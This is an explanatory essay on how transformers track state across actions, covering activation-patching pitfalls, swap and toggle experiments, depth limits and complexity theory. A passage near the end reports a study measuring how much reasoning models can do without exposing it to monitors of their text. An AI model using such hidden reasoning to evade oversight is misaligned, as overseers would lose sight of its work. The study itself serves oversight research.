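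Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same problem with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's activation does, because the neuron had already received both words in the clean run. Corrupting activations in the clean run shows that the completion depends on the head, the neuron and both words.

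If a model instead keeps two copies of a fact and either is enough, corrupting one copy has no effect, while restoring one copy brings back the answer. An experimenter who doesn't know which arrangement the model has needs to patch in both directions.

**Other components can compensate.** Researchers studying how GPT-2 completes sentences with people's names found "backup" heads that take over when the usual head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, switching off a head that normally adds 6 to the log-odds would lower them by only 1.8.

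*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) explains that the standard patching estimate of a component's effect includes its interactions with other components. In GPT-2's circuit for names, the estimate missed some components whose importance depended on others, and it overstated the importance of some. The interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations and are negligible when the network is nearly linear between them. Ranking components one at a time can therefore miss a mechanism that appears only when an experimenter patches several together.

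The lock is an extreme case, because patching a site that carries only the action changes the log-odds of "locked" by −6 in one recipient and +6 in the other, which average to 0. Averaging over both starting states would hide the effect that shows joint use. Li, Guo and Andreas had a similar problem with permutations. When they pooled all their pairs, some patches seemed to restore half of the answer. When they separated the pairs by parity, they found that this half came from averaging two quite different patterns.

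The patch may cover too few layers. An experimenter might replace the file's state at the last token after layer 10, but an attention head in layer 14 might then copy the original state from the first sentence. The answer would stay the same even if the model used the patched state at first.

Tang and colleagues guarded against this by erasing the removal signal at the box number across ranges of layers as well as in single layers, which strengthens their null result there. *Beyond the Training Horizon* also includes patches at several sites within one pass of its repeated layers, and some that continue through later passes.

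*STAGE* (2026) patched a single layer of OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements, on 100 examples in which the target object changed. Only 37% of the patches moved the action towards the one for the new target. The study concludes that the layer contained readable information that did not transfer well to the action. It rightly cautions that this result does not show that the part of the model that produces movements ignores the information.

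The action may work by suppressing a word. Activation patching is poorly suited to finding a signal that keeps a word out of the output, such as the signal for a removal in the box task.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a similar case, in which a model is told not to use a certain word. It patches activations from a run without the instruction into a run with it, one layer at a time, and measures suppression by the forbidden word's probability on 250 prompts. A rise in that probability is hard to interpret because the patched-in activation might promote the word, or the activation it replaced might have suppressed it. A prompt about a lock avoids some of this difficulty because each outcome has its own word.

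### Why an apparent effect can mislead

To find out whether a vector contains a state and an action separately or their finished result, an experimenter may want to patch one direction instead of the whole vector. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activation is

patched = recipient + (p_donor − p_recipient)v

where each p is the size of that run's activation along v. The patch gives the recipient the donor's value in this direction and leaves everything at right angles to it alone.

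Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that patching activations along a single direction can change the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. This can happen when the direction is the sum of two others. The activation along the first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The activation along the second can affect the output but normally has the same value on every prompt. Patching along the sum uses the difference in the first to change the second, which then changes the output.

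Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. An input x produces three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second plus the third. The first value has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so only the third carries the number to the output.

If the recipient input is 1 and the donor input is 5, patching the third value correctly changes the output to 5. Patching along the sum of the first two directions instead changes the recipient's hidden values to (3, 2, 1), which gives an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This second patch appears to work equally well, although the network never uses its second value to copy a number.

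Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Their test sentences introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off as John is giving something to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary", and it relies partly on the order of the two names to do so. The researchers searched the feedforward part of layer 8 for a direction that represents this order. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the entire feedforward part increased it by 8%. When they removed the portion of the direction that can't affect the output, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5%.

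A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the removal. Makelov and colleagues therefore do not reject subspace patching altogether.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a sound direction can also fail the check and be mistaken for an illusion. In the number-copying network, the third value carries the signal, but part of its direction lies in the space that the output weights cancel out. Removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output changes from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5.

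Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The supposedly misleading patch flipped the answer in only 4.2% of cases, while the model gets 91.6% of the sentences right. They regard this as a failure to find anything, not as a misleading success. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself. Wu and colleagues reply that, by that measure, a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would be a reduction of about 50%, although it has almost no practical effect.

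The two groups disagree less about how to run a good experiment. Wu and colleagues criticise another test by Makelov and colleagues because it fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, and such a direction might just make the model return the donor's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. For the lock, a direction that is thought to carry the state should also be tested with both actions, because a direction that merely promotes "locked" would push every recipient towards that answer, whatever the action.

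The problem can also arise when researchers patch individual neurons rather than directions found by training, because, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out, patching neurons is also a form of subspace patching. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that several common methods often produce activations unlike those in normal runs. Some of these departures are harmless, so the paper tests methods for detecting the harmful ones on cases where the right verdict is known. It also cites a proof that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm, so a match found with too much flexibility is weak evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

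Probes raise a different problem, because they can find information that a model does not use. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with versions further trained as assistants. In every model, probes identified with near-perfect accuracy whether negated statements were true. Several base models still answered as if they lacked this information, and further training largely corrected their answers.

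The lock makes probes somewhat more informative than usual. If a vector is just the sum of a state vector and an action vector, the output of any linear probe on it is also the sum of a state effect and an action effect, with no interaction between them, so the probe can't identify the final state in all four cases. A linear probe that succeeds is therefore evidence that the model has combined the two. Success with a non-linear probe wouldn't show this, because the probe could combine them itself. Later layers might not use what the linear probe detects, so patching is still needed to test whether the answer depends on it.

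### What a convincing test must include

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that strong evidence for a circuit comes from several interventions that agree, including on new examples. It also recommends patching unrelated states as a control. Zhang and Li add a simple check, which is that putting an activation's original value back should leave the prediction unchanged. For joint use of a state and an action, a convincing test would need:

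- all four combinations of state and action, with the model right on all four in a single pass;
- an interaction measured in log-odds, with the action's effect reported separately for each starting state;
- some pairs that change only the state and others that change only the action;
- a predicted answer for each type of site, including cases where a correct patch should produce an answer that neither original run gave;
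- patches in both directions, over single layers and ranges of layers, and on groups of components as well as single ones;
- controls that reinsert the original activation or change the state of an unrelated file;
- new files and wordings for any direction found by training, with the share of flipped answers and the effect of patching the whole component.

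## Whether an action rewrites the stored state or redirects the lookup

A model that combines a state with an action can do so in at least two ways. A prompt with three boxes shows the difference:

> The rabbit is in Box R, the sock is in Box S and the toy is in Box T. Swap the contents of Box R and Box S. What is in Box R?

After the swap, Box R holds the sock that was in Box S. A model could store this new arrangement as it reads the swap, or it could keep the old arrangement, record which boxes were swapped, and look up Box S when the question names Box R. Both methods give the correct answer to every question about the boxes, so measuring accuracy can't show which one the model uses.

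Oh and Demberg studied swaps and looked for both methods in four models trained to follow instructions: Gemma2-9B, Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B. They call rewriting the stored state a *global state update* and redirecting the lookup *retrieval conditioned rebinding*. Their results favour retrieval conditioned rebinding.

### Remapping the labels

Both methods can be written in terms of binding IDs, the labels that mark which box and object belong together. Suppose Box R and the rabbit have label 0, Box S and the sock have label 1, and Box T and the toy have label 2. In the rebinding method, a swap of boxes i and j changes none of these labels. It only changes which label the model looks for once it has the question:

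- ρ(k) = j if k = i
- ρ(k) = i if k = j
- ρ(k) = k for every other box

To answer a question about the box with label k, the model looks up the object with label ρ(k). For Box R, ρ(0) = 1, so the answer is the sock, which has label 1. For Box T, ρ(2) = 2, so the answer is still the toy. In a global state update, the model would instead attach new labels to the rabbit and the sock when it reads the swap, and would not need to remap the question.

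### Where the information travels

Oh and Demberg ran three patching experiments on 300 examples. The paired prompts differed in the box the question asks about, the box it swaps with, or the object that is the answer. In each experiment, they copied the residual stream at one token and layer from the original run into the altered run and counted how often the model gave the original answer.

In Gemma2-9B, information about the object stayed at the word "sock" in the description, then moved directly to the end of the prompt in the later layers. The effects of information about the two boxes appeared mainly after the swap and then moved towards the answer position. If the model had built the new arrangement at the swap, it should have linked the sock to Box R there, and information about the sock should have passed through that box's tokens.

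They also patched the full stop that ends the swap sentence and then asked about each of the three boxes. If the model had stored the complete new arrangement at that full stop, the patch would have changed the answers for all the boxes that differed between the runs. It affected only the box in the original question. Patching the colon after "Answer" had a stronger effect for every box, but patching the last token would do this in any working model. The full-stop test could miss an arrangement that the model spreads over several tokens.

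The pattern was the same with five boxes and an extra swap, but the extra swap was a distractor, so the model still had to redirect the lookup only once. Oh and Demberg list chains of swaps as future work.

### The circuit and its pointer

Oh and Demberg used path patching to find a circuit made up of 38 of the 672 attention heads in Gemma2-9B. With the other heads replaced by their average outputs, the circuit ranked the correct object above the other candidates in 89% of new examples. The full model did so in all of them, and random sets of 38 heads did so in 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects. But the circuit is only part of the mechanism. The correct object's average lead was 2.76 logits in the circuit and 8.87 in the full model.

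One head in layer 17 passes on information from the swap sentence. Nine "position updater" heads use it to find the right box, and seventeen "dereferencers" turn the result into a pointer at the final colon. Eleven "answer retrievers" then follow the pointer to the object in the description. This is a lookback like those Prakash and colleagues found, with an extra step in which the swap changes the pointer.

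To test whether the dereferencer heads point to a position, Oh and Demberg patched only their attention patterns, the weights that determine which earlier tokens a head reads. The second prompt listed the boxes in the opposite order and contained other objects, so its correct answer was "egg", the first object in the list. If the heads do point to a position, patching in their weights from this prompt should make them read the first object in the original prompt, the rabbit. The patch raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. In a control that changed the objects but kept the boxes in order, the logit of "egg" rose by only 0.26.

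The control result is unsurprising, because attention weights contain no words and "egg" is not in the original prompt. The result for "rabbit" is more informative, because "rabbit" is not the correct answer to either prompt. But Box R held the rabbit before the swap, so a patch that just stopped the swap from working could have had a similar effect.

A more specific test changed the labels themselves. An attention head compares a *query* vector at the current position with a *key* vector at each earlier one. If the dereferencers match labels, shifting the label in either the query or the keys should move attention to the wrong object, and shifting both should cancel out. The table shows the change in the logarithm of the ratio between attention to the wrong label and attention to the right one:

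| Model | Query shifted | Keys shifted | Both shifted | Random shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 | −0.10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Gemma2-9B shows the expected pattern, and damage to the swap alone would not explain why two shifts cancel. In the Llama models, only the keys matter much, so label matching in this form doesn't explain how they choose the object. Oh and Demberg treat this as a difference between model families, but the effects in Gemma3-12B are about a tenth of those in Gemma2-9B, so only Gemma2-9B provides clear evidence of matching. The evidence for a small circuit comes from more models. In the other three models, circuits of 40 to 83 heads reached accuracies of 0.71 to 0.91, and Llama3.2-3B's circuit did as well as the full model, which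 scored only 0.71.

### Joint use without an updated state

Redirecting the lookup might sound like a way to avoid combining the state and the action, but it does combine them. Here are the answers to "What is in Box R?" for two starting arrangements:

| | No swap | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit in Box R, sock in Box S | rabbit | sock |
| Sock in Box R, rabbit in Box S | sock | rabbit |

This is the same pattern as the toggle, so separate contributions from the arrangement and the swap can't produce all four answers. A model that redirects the lookup gets them right because it uses the swap to select which place in the original arrangement to read.

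After a global update, the model could use the fact that the sock is in Box R at any later point in the text. With a redirected lookup, the model works out that fact only once a question has named Box R, and a question about Box S needs another redirection. A researcher who reads the activations of a model that redirects the lookup would find, just before the question, the old arrangement and a record of the swap, even if the model goes on to answer correctly.

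The difference matters more when there is a second swap. Suppose Boxes R and S swap, then Boxes S and T swap, and the question is about Box T. Its contents came from Box S, and before that from Box R, so the answer is the rabbit. In symbols, the model needs the object with label ρ₁(ρ₂(k)). A model that redirects the lookup has to apply the second swap before the first, unless it has already combined the two. A model that stores each new arrangement needs only one lookup at the end, however many swaps there are.

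### What the model writes down at the swap

Patching traces the information a model uses, which may be less than it stores. Wu and Shomali (2026) tested this difference in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*. Later tokens can access an earlier token only through its cached keys and values, the vectors that attention compares and copies. Wu and Shomali hid the box descriptions from the question and left only the cached vectors for the swap sentence, which names two boxes and no objects.

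Three ordinary models named the right object from those vectors at most 6% of the time. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed how the model read the cache but not what it wrote there, and accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%. The swap sentence's vectors therefore contain information about the objects, although the models can't normally use it to answer. The add-on could do some of the computing itself, as a non-linear probe can, so this result doesn't prove that the vectors already contained the finished arrangement.

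In a version with program variables, they copied the cached vectors for the line "a, b = b, a" from one run of Llama-3.1-8B into another with different values. If the model had used a stored result, it should have answered with the first run's values, but it did so in only 1.3% of cases. In 82%, it applied the swap to the values still visible in the second run. This result, from a different task and method, agrees with Oh and Demberg's account.

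The information was also local. When Wu and Shomali tested simple assignments, their trained readers could recover the variables mentioned in the line but not the others, so the model does not seem to write a new copy of the whole state at each action.

Some actions leave a result that an ordinary model can use. Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, gave Qwen3-8B a sentence that sets register S to "online" or "offline", followed by "M mirrors S". They then removed the first sentence's vectors from the cache and asked about M. In the pairs where changing the removed value changed the model's answer, the answer matched that value in all 99 cases.

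Their probe test comes closer to showing joint use. Two registers had opposite states, and a later sentence named one of them at random. A linear probe on the model's vector at that sentence could recover the named register's state with at least 99% accuracy. This would be impossible if the vector were just a sum of the states and the name, so the model had combined them before it saw any question.

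But the model did not always use the result. It recovered the missing state 94% of the time with the phrase "was made consistent with", but only 52% of the time with "was written from" (chance was 50%). It also did much worse when there were more than two possible values, which may help explain why Wu and Shomali's untrained models couldn't name objects. And because Cai and Cai removed the original statement, their test doesn't show that the model uses the stored result over the original when both are available.

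### Why models trained on permutations differ

Other transformers do use a stored state. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026), researchers took ten looped transformers trained on state tracking and replaced the state at position 8 with one from another input, leaving the later actions unchanged. In all 237 eligible pairs in every model, each state and output from position 9 to position 32 followed the transplanted state.

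Li, Guo and Andreas's permutation models also produced the state at every position, using an associative scan or something close to it. Tang and colleagues suspect that box models behave differently because the prompt names the objects. The permutation task lacks this help because its prompt lists only actions, and the answer is the order they produce.

But Oh and Demberg's models don't work out the result of a swap until they reach the question, even though a swap sentence doesn't name the objects that move. This delay may only require that the answer appear somewhere in the prompt and that a lookup can reach it.

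Training is another likely cause, because Li, Guo and Andreas trained their models to give a result after every action, which ordinary text rarely does. The permutation and box models differ in both training and prompts, so existing results can't show how much each difference matters. Training models on permutations with a single question at the end, or on boxes with a question after every action, would help separate the two effects.

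### Tasks that separate the two methods

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts updates by how a program would write them. The same distinction shows when a lookup is enough:

| Update | Example | Where the new value appears in the prompt | What a late lookup must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| By value | x = 4 | In the action | Find the latest assignment |
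| By reference | x = y, or a swap | In an earlier statement about something else | Change the address |
| By self-reference | x = x + 5, or a toggle | Usually nowhere | Find the old value and change it |

The benchmark ranks swaps as harder than counters because long chains of arbitrary swaps are harder in theory. But a single swap can be easier than a single counter update. After one swap, the answer is still in the text under another box's name, so the model can find it by redirecting the lookup. This may not work for a toggle, because the text may never describe the file as "unlocked".

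*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests this with announcements that a file's lock has been toggled, without giving its new value. When there had been no toggle since the last written value, Qwen3-8B's answers without written reasoning separated locked from unlocked files with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After an odd number of toggles, the score fell to 0.28, below chance, because the model favoured the outdated value. Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 0.85 to 0.56.

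Linear probes on Qwen3-8B also became much less reliable after the toggles, with scores falling from 0.83–0.97 to 0.47–0.69, so there was little sign that the model had stored an updated state but failed to use it. It seems to have looked up the last written value without properly applying the toggle. But these prompts contain a whole history of files and commands, so the same models might handle a single toggle in a short prompt.

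Llama-3.1-8B usually succeeds on Wu and Shomali's line "a = b + 1". With b = 18 and c = 20, the answer for a is 19. When they replaced the line's cached vectors with those for "a = c + 1", the untrained model answered 21 in 64% of cases. Hiding the line "c = 20" reduced this to zero. The model had therefore retrieved 20 from that line and added 1 after the question. This shows that a model can delay an update even when the new value is not in the prompt, and that it can change the retrieved value as well as redirect the lookup.

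Counters give a different result. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked models to count identical items. They replaced the internal states of the last few items with those from a sequence of a different length, then added more items. A model that carries a running count forward should answer with the other sequence's count plus the number of new items, while a model that recounts the text should be unaffected by the edit. gpt-oss-20b gave exactly that sum in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma-4-26B in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. In gpt-oss-20b, the edit had to cover eight items, and editing one, two or four had no effect, so the count is not stored in a single token.

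Dai and Fan then tried the same edit on histories of two swaps in Gemma-4-26B. The two histories had different first swaps, but the researchers replaced only the internal states at the second swap. The reported locations matched the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, compared with 13% to 39% when the researchers put the original states back. The model still reported the first swap correctly every time. If it had looked up each swap separately after the question, it would have taken the first swap from the sentence describing it, and the edit would have had no effect.

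This is the best evidence that general-purpose models can store effects of earlier actions, but it is limited because it comes from one model and the two ranges overlap. The tokens of the second swap might contain the new arrangement, or a combination of the two swaps that the model later applies to the starting arrangement. Changing the starting locations in the other history as well would distinguish these possibilities, because a stored arrangement would carry over the other history's locations, while a combined swap would act on the locations in the prompt.

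## How many actions one forward pass can handle

A model that answers correctly after a single toggle has combined one action with one state. After ten toggles, it needs the joint effect of ten actions, with the same number of layers. A model might handle one update perfectly and run out of layers at the fifth, so success with one toggle is weak evidence of success with ten. A model might also get ten toggles right by counting them, without working out any state in between. The number of actions a model can handle in one pass therefore depends on the kind of action and the method it has learned, as well as on how many layers it has.

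### Why the layers run out

Suppose a model updates the state one action at a time:

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t)

The layer that computes s_t needs s_{t−1} in its input. A layer processes all positions at once, so it can use only what lower layers have written, at the same position or earlier ones. The old state must therefore be ready at least one layer below the new one. If s₁ is ready after layer 4 of a 12-layer model, s₂ is ready after layer 5 at the earliest and s₉ after layer 12, which leaves no layer for a tenth action. This argument holds regardless of layer width or training time. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* uses it to explain why transformers have trouble with long series of changes.

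In practice, updating the state probably takes several layers, since attention has to fetch the old state before a feedforward network can combine it with the action. In Gurnee and colleagues' arithmetic example, Opus 4.5 used about 8% of its depth to double 21. About a fifth of the depth remained after that, enough for two or three more operations at the same rate.

A model can also compute a state too high in the network for it to be useful. In an example from *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Fred takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended footwear for a river bank, but when asked next about an ATM, it said the bank very likely had one. Research on Gemma2-9B suggests why. In the low layers, the vector at "bank" mixed both senses of the word, and only in higher layers did it represent the river sense clearly. If the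 model determines the sense in layer 6, layers 1 to 5 can't use it at any later word. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

The depth argument assumes that the model computes every intermediate state, but some series of actions don't require that. For example, people might be able to toggle or lock a file. Once someone has locked it, its final state depends only on whether the number of toggles since the last "lock" is odd, which leaves it open, or even, which leaves it locked. One attention head could find the last "lock" and others could count the toggles after it, so a few layers would in principle be enough for any number of actions. Where no such shortcut exists, a model can still compose neighbouring actions in an associative scan, which takes about log₂ n rounds for n actions.

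### What the theorems prove

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* cites two proofs about how many layers a transformer needs, whatever method it uses. In 2025, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that about log n layers are both necessary and sufficient to recognise strings of length n from a regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognise, so the result covers locks, boxes and cups as long as the number of possible states is fixed. In 2024, Fagnou and colleagues proved that an entity-tracking task with n changes of state requires about log n layers, and their experiments agreed.

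The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of actions, so composing a thousand actions takes about 10 rounds and composing a million takes about 20. A 96-layer model that used four layers per round could complete 24 rounds, enough for any prompt that people are likely to write. But the proof that logarithmic depth is enough shows only that suitable weights exist. Training may not produce them, as Siems, Grazzi and colleagues saw with permutations written as code.

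The necessity half of the theorem concerns a transformer whose number of layers stays fixed while its input grows without limit. To study such a machine, theorists compare it with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Two classes of problems matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve, using gates that can take a majority vote over any number of inputs.
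- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve with a depth that grows like log n, using gates with at most two inputs.

In both classes the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the input. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

Merrill and colleagues showed that a TC⁰ circuit can simulate a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. Roughly, this is because majority gates can add up many terms in constant depth, as attention requires, and a fixed number of such layers still has constant depth.

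Tracking five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is one of the hardest problems in NC¹, meaning that every other problem in the class can be converted into it. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track the objects through sequences of every length, TC⁰ circuits could too, and TC⁰ would equal NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. If they do, no such transformer exists, and none can track repeated swaps among five boxes through sequences of every length either.

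This argument doesn't apply to three or four objects. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that a fixed number of layers is enough for those, because the rearrangements break down into a few stages of counting, one of which is parity. But the limit can be much tighter in practice than in theory. The small transformers that Zhang and Li trained lost the exact order of three or four objects too, and kept only the parity.

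The theorem also doesn't determine how many actions any particular model can handle. It rules out a single network that works for sequences of every length, but a given network might still handle 50 or 500 rearrangements of five objects.

### Which limits depend on an unproved conjecture

The claim that fixed-depth transformers can't track five objects indefinitely depends on the unproven conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. So does Merrill and Sabharwal's result that more layers are necessary for regular languages. Their result that the added layers are sufficient doesn't depend on the conjecture, because they prove it by construction. The depth argument for a model that works through the states one by one doesn't depend on it either.

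AI systems settled many old questions in complexity theory during 2026, so the status of the TC⁰ versus NC¹ question should be given with a date. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model as of 7 October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none with a title about TC⁰ and NC¹. In November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, explains that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. It concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which could be much weaker than ordinary circuits.

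No proof that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but one could come soon. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026), published on 25 November, describes two lower bounds that OpenAI had released the evening before. One was for matrix multiplication, and Aaronson had never expected a bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

Proving that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ may also take a smaller advance than it seems. A majority-gate circuit of depth d needs at least about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires to compute the parity of n bits, with c about 2.41. Chen and Tell proved in 2019 that a bound of this form would separate TC⁰ from NC¹ if it held for one of the hardest problems in NC¹ and for every c above 1.

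### Following a path without writing it down

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many dependent steps a model can learn to take inside one pass. They used graphs in which several paths of equal length lead out from a starting point. Here is a small one with two paths:

> Links: C–D, B–T, S–A, D–E, A–B, S–C. Start at S. The target is T. What is the first step?

The answer is A, because the path runs from S through A and B to T. Nothing near S distinguishes A from C, so the model has to start at T, find B, and from B find A. Xu and colleagues count this as three steps, which is the length of the path. Reaching the answer by tracing a path of m steps backwards takes m − 1 look-ups. They left out two-step paths, where the answer is right next to the target and an induction head could copy it.

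The model's current position in the chain works like a state, and each look-up depends on the one before. But the action is always the same (go back one link), so the task tests how many times a model can repeat an update, not whether it can combine a state with different actions.

Each model trained on paths of a single length and received feedback only on its final answer, so a model that could do two of four look-ups learned nothing from that partial success.

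| Model | How it learned the task | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4 | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

A path length counts here if the model did better than chance with at least one number of branches. The statistical test was strict, but a model could pass it and still get many graphs wrong. Xu and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in GPT-5.4, which outsiders can't fine-tune, and it reached five steps without examples.

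Too few layers probably did not cause the small transformer's three-step limit, although these numbers fit the depth argument. Adding layers did not get it past three steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which small transformers solved at least 15 steps almost perfectly after training on a mixture of short and long problems. A model trained that way can learn to do one look-up, then two, and so on, whereas a model trained only on six-step paths has to learn the whole method at once.

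The researchers' own models showed the same gap between finding a method and using it. Models trained directly on paths of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, trained on shorter paths, did better than chance on paths of up to eight steps. When the researchers trained models to write out the path backwards, the models solved 20-step paths after only 20 training updates.

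The limit on actions per forward pass could be higher for prompts about boxes and locks. Ordinary text describes both short and long series of events, so it is closer to the mixed training than to the training in this experiment. But training on ordinary text seldom rewards a model for getting the state exactly right.

On paths longer than those in its training, Qwen2.5-7B found the right path but named the wrong point on it in 95% of its errors. A model that works back from the target and stops too early would be expected to make this mistake. When the small transformer solved graphs with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the right path. When it failed, its attention was spread almost evenly over the paths. Both findings fit a search backwards from the target, but neither shows which activations the answer depends on, as a patching experiment could.

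### Measuring hidden work in minutes

Most tasks don't have a known number of steps, so *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and co-authors, June 2026) measures tasks by the time a person would need. The researchers tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions about subjects such as maths, code and general knowledge, and blocked written reasoning before the answer. They wanted to find out how much reasoning a model could do without revealing it to anyone who monitors its text.

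For each model, they plotted success rate against human solving time and found the time at which a fitted curve crossed 50%. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. This time has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, although the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days. An earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write out their reasoning, found a doubling time of 182 days.

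The human times are partly guesses. Ward and colleagues had measurements for some question sets, ran small trials for others and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. As a check, they measured difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens o3-mini needed to answer correctly. On that scale, GPT-5.5 reached questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens.

Three minutes of human work can't be converted into a number of actions. A person might spend the three minutes on twenty dependent steps, or on checking twenty separate possibilities that a transformer can check in parallel. Some of the questions also test recall, so a model may recall an answer that a person would have to work out. Some tasks had longer answers, which take several forward passes.

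### The jump with GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, researchers ran 37 of these question sets on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 did so on four. With so many nearly perfect scores, the curve no longer gives a stable estimate. On the 31 sets with short answers, a direct fit put Astra's horizon at 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, and assuming Astra would fail them all, lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Instead dropping the sets on which Astra's results hardly varied gave an estimate of 9 minutes.

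Their own best guess was 15 to 40 minutes. But the imaginary failures do much of the work in that estimate, and Astra might well solve some tasks that take a person two hours. The scores on individual tasks are more informative. The descriptions in this table give the usual form of each task, and the versions in the test may differ in detail:

| Task | What it demands | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
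| N-hop lookup | Following a chain of n references | 63% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne | Keeping track of an object and of who saw it move | 59% | 99% |
| Test-case prediction | Working out what a program returns for an input | 54% | 98% |
| Tower of London | Planning how to move coloured balls between pegs | 37% | 70% |
| Hash | Computing a function that scrambles its input | 4% | 20% |

Test-case prediction comes closest to applying different actions to a state. Each line of a program can change a variable, and the effect of a line such as "x = x + 5" depends on the old value. But a reader can often guess the result from the program's purpose. If a function sorts a list, for example, the reader can predict the output without following the individual swaps.

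Sally-Anne questions resemble the box task. In the classic version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look. The marble usually moves only once, so a model has to decide which facts apply to Sally more than it has to keep updating a state. The Tower of London has a clear transition function: a move takes the top ball from one peg and puts it on another. But the solver also has to choose the moves, so a wrong answer may come from poor planning rather than a faulty update.

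In n-hop lookup, as in the graphs of Xu and colleagues, the model repeats one operation, and every item it needs is in the prompt. Astra made no mistakes with up to ten hops, but its score would be the same whether it took ten steps in a row or used a method with fewer steps. For example, it could link each item to the one it refers to in a first round. It could then double the length of the jumps to two, four and eight places, as in an associative scan, and combine jumps in a fifth round to cover all ten.

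Hash functions leave much less room for shortcuts. Their designers want every part of the input to affect the output in a complicated way, so a model usually has to apply each update to the result of the last. Astra's 20% is what one would expect if long series of dependent updates remained hard. But the arithmetic may be hard too, and one can't tell from the score alone how much each difficulty contributes.

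The researchers added filler tokens (a sequence of numbers) to the prompt, which gave Astra more positions to compute at but no more layers. With 500 filler tokens, its score on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points, which suggests that Astra was partly limited on those problems by a lack of room for parallel work. On the hash task, 1,000 filler tokens raised its score by only 4.5 points.

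### Chains of remembered facts

Another set of tests asked Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, questions in which each fact leads to the next. One question starts from a city and asks for the inventor after whom its airport is named. The model then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Harder versions describe the city indirectly. Each model answered every version 20 or 50 times, with no reasoning tokens:

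| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with "the longest river through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birth city" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

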